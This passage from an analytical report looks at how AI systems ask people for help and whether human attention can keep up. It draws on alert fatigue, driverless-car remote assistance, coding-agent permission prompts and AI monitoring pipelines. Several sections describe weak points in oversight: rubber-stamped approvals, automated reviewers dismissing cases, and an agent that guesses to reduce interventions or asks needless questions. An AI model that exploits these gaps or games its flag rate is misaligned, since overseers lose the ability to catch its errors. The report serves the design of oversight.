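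Clinicians who received one more reminder per patient visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits made no detectable difference. This suggests that receiving many or redundant alerts in each piece of work wears people down more than being busy overall.

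If the 30% figure reflects cause and effect, each reminder beyond about three per visit reduces the total number accepted. For example, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders when there are three per visit accepts 0.60 reminders per visit. With four, the acceptance rate falls to 14% and the number accepted to 0.56. With five, they fall to 9.8% and 0.49. However, Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, so differences in their patients or habits could explain some of the effect. Clinicians who received more drug alerts were more likely to accept reminders, and nobody has a good explanation for that.

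Time alone seems to matter less. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and found no steady decline in how often clinicians accepted them, but they cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

### Slow, wrong and reflexive answers

These override rates combine several kinds of failure that affect a learner differently. A slow answer delays the learner but still teaches it the right thing. Robots stood idle for an average of 26 time steps under ThriftyDAgger and 38 under SafeDAgger, partly because several robots could be waiting for the same person. A learner can tolerate such delays if it can pause safely, but not if it is driving a car.

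A wrong answer from someone who has considered the question does more harm, because it can eliminate the correct rule. Some evidence suggests that heavy alerting makes these errors more common. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of patient monitoring, includes studies that linked frequent false alarms to poorer clinical decisions. Of the 48 studies it found on alerts, 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones. In some hospitals, staff had deliberately switched alarms off.

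A reflexive answer is one that a person gives without considering the question. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss the ones that matter. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses in British hospitals who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. Those data were collected at a single point in time and are partly self-reported, so they can't show that the alerts caused the difference.

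Bad timing can also lead people to dismiss alerts, even when they receive few of them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another reason.

For a learner that asks permission, the equivalent of a habitual override is a habitual "yes". Suppose 1% of its questions should get a "no", and the person approves 90% of all questions without reading them but answers the rest correctly. The person then misses 90% of the questions that needed a "no". Yet 99.1% of the answers are correct, so an average error rate would make this person look like an excellent supervisor. Operators could find the problem by mixing in questions whose right answer is "no", although this adds to the number of questions.

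### Asking the same question more than once

A majority vote corrects errors that are independent. With an odd number n of answers, each wrong with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are wrong. At p = 0.1, three answers give a wrong majority 2.8% of the time and five give one 0.9% of the time, so five are needed for 99% confidence. At p = 0.3, which is close to the rate at which Google's crowdworkers differed from the experts on the harder task, 29 answers still fall short and 31 are needed.

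The learner can save some of these answers by stopping early when people agree. One rule is to keep asking until one answer is ahead by a fixed margin:

| Chance that each answer is wrong | Fixed panel for 99% confidence | Lead needed if the learner can stop early | Average answers with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 3 | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 31 | 6 | 14.8 |

Putting each question to a panel multiplies the query counts from theory by the panel size. With fixed panels, the 20-step binary search takes 100 answers at p = 0.1 and 620 at p = 0.3, and still has up to an 18% chance of at least one wrong step. The agnostic lower bounds are higher because they also cover questions on which people split almost evenly.

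Asking more people doesn't correct errors they all share. Suppose each answer has a 30% chance of being wrong because everyone misunderstands a quarter of the questions in the same way and makes independent errors on about 7% of the rest. A panel of 31 is almost always right on the questions people understand but unanimously wrong on the other quarter, so the error rate stays at 25% even if the learner asks more people.

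The crowdworkers who labeled ads for Google may have shared a reading of the policy that differed from the experts' reading. Independent mistakes should largely cancel out over 100,000 labels, yet the larger model learned more from a few hundred expert labels. The crowd data also contained few violations and few borderline ads, which could also explain the result.

Approving questions without reading them is also a shared error, and a majority vote makes it worse. Suppose three people each independently approve 90% of questions without reading them. One person alone would catch 10% of the requests that should be refused. A majority vote would catch only 2.8%, because at least two of the three must read the same question. Requiring all three to approve would catch 27%, but one person's mistaken "no" would then block a harmless request.

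Asking one person the same question again is unlikely to correct a misreading and may make later answers worse. Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats, and Simon's teachers were reluctant to answer questions that seemed pointless. A question repeated to check an earlier answer seems pointless to the person who receives it.

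## Deployed systems that ask people for help

Driverless taxis, coding agents and some medical screening programs already ask people for help during ordinary work. Their logs cover far more questions than any experiment, but companies publish only parts of them, and often leave out the most important number for this subject, the rate at which the system asks.

### What makes a driverless car ask

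Driverless vehicles use remote assistance, contacting a person in an office for advice. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes driverless trucks that ask about things like unusual road closures. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to do something safe on its own, such as pulling off the freeway.

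Waymo says in its reply that its taxis contact a human agent in ambiguous situations where more context might help, even if the car could confidently proceed. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the car is occupied or clean. In harder ones, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle. The car stays in control throughout and can reject the advice.

A Motional vehicle stops and sends a human agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. This resembles the kitchen robots' multiple-choice questions, because approving a plan takes less effort than making one.

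Waymo puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds", including the time the agent spends thinking. Transmission accounts for little of this time. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on the companies' replies, gives average one-way delays of between 100 and 300 milliseconds.

A remote agent can answer quickly and still be wrong. The same report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from an agent. All the companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

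### How often cars ask

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles need help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, but said that requests per mile had fallen materially over time and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. May Mobility argued that the companies' figures aren't comparable because nobody has standardised them.

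An earlier case supports May Mobility's point. In 2023, a news story said that workers at Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo, intervened every 2.5 to five miles. Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023) quotes Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, as replying that the figure counted sessions the cars had opened, often before it was clear they needed help. The cars resolved many of these before anyone looked, and many others were quick requests for confirmation. Cruise put the rate at one session every four to five miles, and Vogt said that sessions took up 2–4% of driverless time. If the cars averaged 12 miles per hour, a typical session lasted between 24 seconds and a minute.

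Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. If 15 vehicles each spent 2% of their time in sessions with an assistant, the assistant would be busy for at most 30% of a shift. With 20 vehicles at 4% each, that would rise to at most 80%.

Motional is the only one of the seven that gave Markey figures showing how its requests have changed. Unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. Motional attributes the drop to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance, and says that plans reviewed by people can become training data. However, it didn't disclose the total number of interactions. If other requests per mile stayed constant, total requests per mile fell by about 89%. If other requests became more common, the total fell by less, or not at all.

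### What staffing figures reveal

Companies are more willing to publish how many people they employ. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent.

Figures for two Chinese companies come from the trade press. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) repeats a newsletter's account of a WeRide earnings call, and Huxiu's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026) reports on Pony.ai.

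| Company | Vehicles per remote worker |
|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | 15–20 |
| WeRide, one year before the figure below | 10 |
| WeRide, 2025 | 40 |
| WeRide in Saudi Arabia | 3 |
| Pony.ai, before its latest increase | 20 |
| Pony.ai, September 2026 | 30 |
| Waymo, February 2026 | 43 |

This table doesn't rank the cars by how well they drive. Human Progress argues from Waymo's ratio that the system handles the vast majority of situations without requesting human input. That may well be true, but the ratio doesn't establish it.

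Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles in that time, so there are roughly 10.6 seconds of staff time per mile. If the cars opened sessions as often as Cruise's did, every four to five miles, the staff would have between 42 and 53 seconds for each one. That is within the range estimated above for Cruise, and Waymo says that most requests never need an answer. Waymo's staffing is therefore compatible with a request rate as high as Cruise's, but equally with a rate ten times lower and agents who spend most of their shift waiting. The staffing figure gives only an upper limit on how many questions people can answer.

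The ratio also depends on which cars and agents are counted. At an average of 15 miles per hour, covering four million miles a week would take only about 1,600 cars driving at any moment, or 23 per agent, which is not far from Cruise's figure. But Waymo's 70 agents include a team that deals with collisions, police and towing, so fewer than 70 are available for routine questions, which raises the number of cars per agent.

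Regulation affects the ratio too. Human Progress notes that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles and have since loosened the rule, so some of the improvement in China may reflect that change. WeRide's figure for Saudi Arabia is one-thirteenth of its overall figure, and it isn't clear whether that comes from local rules, caution in a new market or cars that need more help there.

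### The San Francisco blackout

An average rate reveals little about what happens when many cars ask at once. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service in the area.

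Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. A surge in requests could easily cause such a failure. As a rough calculation, 70 agents who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 140 a minute. If 700 cars request help at once, the last one waits five minutes, possibly at a junction. The real delay could be longer, because Waymo sends each request only to agents certified to handle it.

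Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some stuck robotaxis were also blocking others, so agents might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

The outage also fit the theory poorly. A KWIK learner never needs to ask about something its earlier answers have settled. Waymo's cars kept asking for confirmation at one dark signal after another, although the cause was the same everywhere. Each junction has its own traffic, so one answer couldn't have covered them all, but a single message that the power was out might have prevented many questions. Waymo has since begun sending its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively".

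Waymo said it had set up the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment and was now adjusting them to suit its larger fleet. So its request rate should fall partly because the cars' software has learned more, and partly because Waymo has changed its rules for when a car needs to check.

### Coding agents

Coding agents ask people for permission and for clarification. A fixed rule triggers a permission request whenever the agent is about to take a certain type of action. The agent asks for clarification when it judges that it doesn't know how to proceed. Only clarification requests count as ambiguity flags in this report.

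Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed public data on both kinds, covering late 2025 and early 2026. Much of the data concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A "turn" runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, has a question or is interrupted. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier.

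In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty. It also warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the result. Complex tasks contain more decisions, so the number of questions could double even if the agent were no more likely to ask about any given decision.

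Anthropic had Claude classify why the agent stopped:

| Reason the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Offering a choice and clarifying a request, the two reasons closest to ambiguity-flagging, together account for 48% of stops. In most other stops, the agent needs something only the user can supply, such as a password, and would have to ask for it even if it better understood what people want.

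Users also interrupt the agent, sometimes to provide information it could have asked for. In about 32% of interruptions, they supply missing technical context or corrections. New users interrupt in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. If the 32% applies equally to both groups, users supply such context or corrections in roughly 1.6% to 2.9% of turns. This estimate includes some corrections of plain mistakes rather than ambiguities, but it omits wrong guesses that nobody noticed.

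More experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often but use manual approval less. Claude Code asks for permission before each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions do this in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 do it in over 40%. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch for trouble, which would explain why they interrupt more. Alternatively, people who dislike frequent prompts may change the setting as they get to know the product. The comparison is also between accounts of different ages, and people who use a tool 750 times may have been unusual from the start.

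Anthropic reports in an engineering post that users accept 93% of permission prompts. This rate is as hard to interpret as the high rate at which doctors override hospital alerts. Users would accept 93% of prompts if they read every one and objected to 7% of the proposed actions. They would also accept 93% if they read only half the prompts, objected to 14% of those actions, and approved the rest by reflex. In that case, half of the actions they would have objected to would go ahead.

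For agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, the data cover single actions rather than whole sessions. Human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Claude Code, by contrast, asks questions more often as tasks get harder. Human involvement probably falls on complex tasks because approving every step is impractical when there are hundreds, so on long tasks more depends on whether the agent can tell when to ask.

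Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Together, these changes are better evidence of improvement than the drop in interventions alone, because an agent could also reduce interventions by guessing more, but its success rate would then probably suffer. However, these users are experts working with their own company's product.

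None of these figures includes how long people take to answer. Nearly half the actions in Anthropic's wider data were in software engineering, where people can usually test the result and undo a mistake.

### A screening program that calls in a second reader

Medical screening is a rare case with both a referral rate and a measure of what the system missed. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports on a trial that randomly assigned about 80,000 women to this procedure or to one in which a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Mammograms that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one.

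The 39,996 women in the program's group needed 46,345 readings, so at most 16% of them had a second reading. That was 44% fewer readings than in the other group. Radiologists nevertheless found more cancers in the program's group, 6.1 per 1,000 women compared with 5.1. They could see the program's scores, which may have helped them as much as the second readings did.

The program refers scans that look dangerous, not scans it finds ambiguous, and a radiologist reads every scan, so the program never decides a case alone. The trial is still informative because missed cancers usually become apparent later, so researchers can check a low referral rate against the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings. A 2026 follow-up found that these cancers were no more common in the program's group.

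### Reading a flag rate

Most deployed systems have no equivalent of that follow-up. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, its instructions leave 300 of them open, and it flags 100, for a flag rate of 1%. Earlier answers may have taught it how to handle the other 200, or it may be guessing on them and getting half wrong. The rate could also be 1% because its operators kept it away from most of the hard cases.

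Companies have reasons to raise or lower how often their cars request help. Vogt said in 2023 that there wasn't "a huge cost benefit" in reducing Cruise's remote assistance much further, because it was useful to have people review some situations, Gizmodo reported. A company that thinks this way will have its cars request help more often than they need to, while one that is short of staff will be tempted to have them request it less often than they should.

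Waymo told Markey that in its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers did in the same areas. If that comparison is fair, Waymo isn't keeping its requests for help down by accepting a lot of serious crashes. It could still be accepting smaller errors, such as blocked lanes, which don't appear in injury statistics.

The rate at which a deployed system asks for help may partly reflect a narrow operating area. Waymo served six US cities in February 2026. By August it was deploying cars to 15, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that they kept encountering situations they weren't prepared for. A rate measured on familiar streets doesn't show how often the same cars would ask, or should ask, somewhere new.

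The most direct check is to have people review a random sample of the decisions the system did not flag. In the example above, a system that guesses makes 100 errors in 9,900 unflagged decisions, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The check works much less well for rare errors, because if one unflagged decision in a million is wrong, people need to review about three million to have the same chance of finding an error.

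## Is there enough human attention?

A flag rate becomes a workload once we know how many decisions a system makes and how long people take to answer its questions. A simple budget multiplies these together:

hours a day = agents × decisions per agent per day × flag rate × minutes per answer ÷ 60

### A budget for 30,000 agents

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Suppose each agent makes 100 consequential decisions a day and flags 1% of them, and a person takes two minutes to answer each flag. The last three numbers are assumptions.

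The agents would ask 30,000 questions a day. Answering them would take 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour shifts. A team of 100 people could answer 24,000 questions a day, so it could sustain a flag rate of 0.8%. Here is what happens when one assumption changes at a time:

| Assumption changed | Hours a day | Eight-hour shifts | Highest flag rate 100 people can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 125 | 0.8% |
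| 10 decisions per agent | 100 | 12.5 | 8% |
| 1,000 decisions per agent | 10,000 | 1,250 | 0.08% |
| 10 seconds per answer | 83 | 10 | 9.6% |
| 15 minutes per answer | 7,500 | 938 | 0.11% |
| Three people answer each question | 3,000 | 375 | 0.27% |
| Flag rate of 0.1% | 100 | 12.5 | 0.8% |

The number of consequential decisions is especially hard to estimate. Anthropic's monitoring software analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, or about 1,100 per agent per day. Assuming that 100 of these are consequential means treating roughly one in eleven as important enough to ask about.

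Anthropic's monitoring also gives real rates to compare with the assumed 1%. The software blocked about one decision in 47,000, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. A separate system that examines records afterwards flags one or two cases per 1,000, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). That rate would take 100 to 200 hours a day in the example. But these systems look for misbehaviour, and an agent can behave well while guessing what someone meant, so the right rate for ambiguity could be much higher.

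The load is small for someone who runs a few agents. Each agent in the example asks one question a day, so a person with ten agents spends 20 minutes a day answering, and a person with 240 agents spends eight hours. Whether there is enough attention depends largely on the number of agents per person, and the amount of work that agents do is growing fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, received about a billion code changes in 2025 and by mid-2026 was on pace for 14 billion a year. If agents' decisions grew fourteenfold and the number of people stayed the same, the flag rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.07% to keep the hours constant. Human code review has already become the bottleneck inside Anthropic.

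### Questions that wait for the same person

A team with exactly enough hours for its questions will still fall behind, because questions arrive unevenly. Suppose questions reach one person at random times and take two minutes to answer on average, with a lot of variation. By a standard queueing formula, the average wait is 2ρ/(1 − ρ) minutes, where ρ is the share of time the person is busy. The wait is eight minutes if the person is busy 80% of the time and 38 minutes at 95%. Removing a fifth of the questions at 95% would cut the wait to about six minutes, so needless questions can use up the person's time and also greatly delay answers to other questions.

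*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies this problem for a person coordinating several coding agents. Agents can answer some of their questions by searching the software's tests or its history of reported issues. A successful search spares the person an interruption, but searches can fail. Under the best policy, an agent with no other work left chooses whether to search again or ask by comparing the number of failed searches with two thresholds.

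The burden of asking also depends on how many questions are already waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) includes this in the learning problem by making the penalty for asking depend on how busy the experts are. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a system that tracks how much work a person has already done and keeps the total between a lower and an upper limit.

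Such limits protect people's time, but the system has to decide the remaining cases itself. If it asks less readily when the queue is long, it will guess most often when many things go wrong at once, as in the San Francisco blackout.

### Sharing answers across copies

The budget assumes a constant flag rate. If all the agents share one learner, the rate should fall, because an answer given to one agent also applies to the others.

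Suppose a learner needs at most 1,000 answers. If each of the 30,000 agents learned separately, they could ask 30 million questions in total, which would keep 100 people busy for more than three years. A learner shared by all the agents would ask at most 1,000, which one person could answer in 33 hours. A KWIK bound holds for inputs in any order, so combining the agents' inputs into one stream doesn't raise the bound.

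However, KWIK theory also assumes that each answer arrives before the next input. The agents in the example make about 4,200 decisions in the two minutes that one answer takes. If a new ambiguity affects 1% of decisions, about 42 agents will run into it before the first answer arrives. In the worst case, every agent raises the same question at once, and people spend 1,000 hours answering it instead of two minutes. In general, if up to k inputs can arrive before an answer, a bound of B questions rises to kB.

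The learner can restore the original bound by sending one question at a time and checking after each answer whether the waiting questions still need to be asked. But 100 unrelated questions would then take 200 minutes, while 100 people working in parallel could answer them all in two minutes. Holding back only questions that look alike would be better. Some duplicates would still get through, because questions with the same cause don't always look similar.

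Many answers also apply to only one task. A choice between two designs for one program may not help an agent working on another. If four-fifths of the questions are of this kind, even perfect sharing of answers cuts the 1,000 hours a day only to 800. New kinds of task also bring new ambiguities. If operators introduce 100 kinds of task a day and each needs 50 answers, people will spend 167 hours a day answering for as long as this continues.

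Sharing answers also spreads mistakes. If a tired reviewer wrongly approves something that comes up in 1% of decisions, the agents will repeat the error 30,000 times a day. It therefore makes sense to ask several people any question whose answer will be widely reused, which adds little work per decision when one answer serves thousands of decisions.

### The case that asking is impractical

Hiring more people helps little in the worst case. A learner that must never guess may need over a billion answers to learn a conjunction of 30 features. At two minutes per answer, 100 people would need 122 years. Ten times as many people could handle only about three more features in the same time.

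Soares's objection is different and doesn't depend on such large numbers. He imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether human-shaped things need brains, the programmers have long since lost interest. It is obvious to people that brains matter more than elevation, but it may not be obvious to the system.

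At two minutes per answer, one person can answer 1,200 questions in a 40-hour week. The system would have asked about 2,400 questions, or two weeks of work, before it reached brains. Our team of 100 could answer that many in an hour. But people can't know that question 2,401 is the important one, and by then they have good reason to think that none of the system's questions are useful.

The number of questions also grows quickly if features matter only in combination. Suppose the training data leave the role of 1,000 features unclear. Asking about each one takes 33 hours, but asking about every pair takes 499,500 questions, or about eight years of one person's working time.

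A rule for when to stop asking could make things worse. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) describes a robot that picks questions people find easy and stops when further questions aren't worth the effort. This saves time if the robot asks the important questions early. But in Soares's example, a long run of useless answers about wind might lead the system to infer that it had nothing left to learn.

### Rare cases and what models already know

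Worst-case bounds assume an adversary or a very unlucky order of inputs, and most systems will face neither. On random inputs, a threshold learner that never guessed needed fewer than 30 questions. So the bounds don't show that a typical system would overwhelm its operators.

Rare cases still matter in a large fleet. With 3 million consequential decisions a day, a dangerous ambiguity that affects one decision in a million comes up three times a day. If the learner flagged only those three decisions, people could answer its questions in six minutes. But because dangerous cases are so rare, a learner that also flags 1% of harmless decisions by mistake would ask 30,000 unimportant questions a day alongside the three important ones. Reviewers who have learned to approve without reading may then miss those three.

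Soares suggests a reply to his own objection. A system with a good enough model of humans may already have the information to work out that people care more about brains than breezes. The difficulty would be getting it to use that information correctly. Current language models support the first part of this reply, since they would have no trouble with the question about brains. Experiments also support the second part, because many models recognised ambiguous questions when asked about them but then answered without seeking clarification.

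He also suggests studying how people learn concepts from very few examples, citing work by Tenenbaum and colleagues. In that account, a child who sees three different horses, each called a "horse", has good reason to apply the word to horses and not to all animals. If the word meant any animal and 1% of animals were horses, the chance that three random examples were all horses would be one in a million. A learner that reasons this way can dismiss "all animals" without asking a human.

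The same reasoning goes wrong on the tank photographs. If half of all tanks are in sunshine, the chance that 100 random photographs of tanks are all sunny is about one in 10³⁰. The learner would conclude with near certainty that the person wants only tanks in sunshine, so it would not ask. It wrongly treats the photographs as random examples, when the photographers took them all on one day. A good model of what people usually mean therefore needs to include how people choose bad examples.

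### Ranking questions by stakes

If there isn't enough time for every question, people should answer the important ones first. One simple rule is to ask when

chance that the guess is wrong × cost of the error > cost of asking

In this example, asking a question takes two minutes of someone's time. If a badly chosen file name wastes five minutes, the agent should ask only when its guess has more than a 40% chance of being wrong. If deleting the wrong database would waste 1,000 hours, the agent should ask even when the chance of error is just over one in 30,000.

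Asking is more valuable when one answer applies to many cases. An error that wastes one minute and has a 5% chance of happening isn't worth a question by itself. But if the same choice comes up 1,000 times, guessing wastes an expected 50 minutes, which a single answer can prevent.

Similar ideas appear in research on robots and assistants that learn what people want. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food on a grid and can take only four steps. Only two plans could plausibly be best, and both collect the cherry and leave the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. Common methods would ask about every item equally often. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) points out that an assistant that learns while it helps can likewise reduce the uncertainty that affects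 its decisions. An assistant that only gives advice can also take more risks than one that acts alone, because the person can reject a bad suggestion, although noticing that it is bad takes attention too.

This way of choosing questions partly answers Soares. If none of the system's plans would affect the wind, it has no reason to ask about wind. Its best plan depends heavily on whether brains matter, so it would ask about brains early.

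But a powerful system might well consider plans that change the landscape or the weather. It would then have to estimate how much people would mind while it is still learning what they care about. If it assigns the same probability to altitude mattering enormously as to brains mattering enormously, ranking questions by stakes won't put the ones about brains first. Ranking by stakes needs a reasonable prior about human values before it can save many questions.

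The ranking also has to be more accurate as the number of questions grows. With a flag rate of 1%, a team of 100 can answer four-fifths of the questions, so a dangerous one gets an answer unless it ranks in the bottom fifth. With a flag rate of 10%, the team can answer only 8%, so a dangerous question has to rank in the top 8%. Operators can reduce the risk of missing one by always requiring an answer before certain actions, such as deleting data, but those answers take up some of the team's hours.

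### Learning when people want to be asked

In a comment on Arbital's *inductive ambiguity* page, Christiano suggested that a system should follow people's wishes about how it reasons, including when to stop and check what they meant.

The suggestion would work well on Soares's example. After a few questions about wind, the programmers could say they don't want any more questions about the weather, which might save them a week. One preference can cover thousands of questions, so a system could learn a useful set of preferences from fairly little human input. Current agents also respond to this kind of instruction. In experiments by Pu and colleagues, an agent asked fewer than half as many questions when its prompt described the user as very busy as when it described a user waiting to help.

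That agent also got less of its work right, and people may accept too large a drop in correctness. Experienced users of Claude Code often switch to automatic approval. A system that inferred their preferences from this behaviour might conclude that they never want to be asked for approval, although they would probably want to be asked before a disastrous mistake.

A better target is what people would want if they knew what the agent was about to get wrong. Operators could collect evidence about this by showing people a sample of the agent's guesses and asking whether it should have checked. Reviewing 300 guesses a day would take ten hours, which is manageable. This would reveal common annoyances quickly, but the sample would rarely include the one guess in a million that mattered most.

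People also can't have a specific preference about a distinction they have never noticed. They can only give a general instruction, such as "ask if I would be surprised by what you are about to do". To follow it, the system has to predict what would surprise them, and it will fail exactly when its model of them is wrong. So Christiano's suggestion could remove most of the irrelevant questions, but it is much less certain to produce the important ones.

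### AI models that answer for people

Another way to save attention is to let a second AI model answer the questions. If it could settle 95% of the 30,000 questions in the example, people would have 1,500 left to answer, which would take 50 hours of work a day.

Anthropic already handles its monitoring records in a similar way. Mint reports that Anthropic's software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach people. At two minutes each, reading all 100,000 would take 3,333 hours a week, or 83 people working full time. Reading 50 takes less than two hours. But people see only one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the automated review is right about the rest.

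People can test this by sampling the dismissed transcripts, as they would a system's unflagged decisions. If the review wrongly dismisses 1% of them, reading 300 takes ten hours and will probably reveal an error. If it wrongly dismisses only one in 10,000, an equally reliable check takes 1,000 hours. A stand-in saves a great deal of work when occasional errors are tolerable, but when they aren't, people must spend much of the saved time checking.

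Checking one model against another takes less human time than having people check it. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation for harm after it responds. On one model, this found 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the classifier, so if the classifier finds only 80% of what careful people would flag, we can conclude only that self-assessment finds about 62%.

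Both of these systems look for harmful behaviour. A stand-in for an ambiguity-flagging learner must decide what a person meant, which is harder, and it may have learned from much the same text as the agent that asks. If neither model considers that some files might be off limits, the stand-in will approve the plan. Its answer will also eliminate the correct rule from the version space, so the learner won't ask a person about it later. A stand-in should therefore be an ambiguity-flagging learner too, and pass on the questions that its own evidence doesn't settle. Those questions then count towards the query burden.

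Code can answer some questions, such as whether a program still passes its tests. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends automating checks that code can do faster and more reliably, and seeking human judgment where it would change the decision. It also lists requests that a stand-in for a person can't meet just by predicting what that person would say, such as supplying credentials or accepting responsibility for a judgment.

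Operators can check a stand-in once for many agents, but they have to repeat much of the work when they replace the model or give it new kinds of question. Checking also requires people who can recognise a wrong answer. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) raises the problem of how less capable supervisors, human or machine, can oversee more capable systems. If reviewers don't understand the plans a stand-in is asked about, reading a larger sample of its answers won't tell them how often it is wrong.
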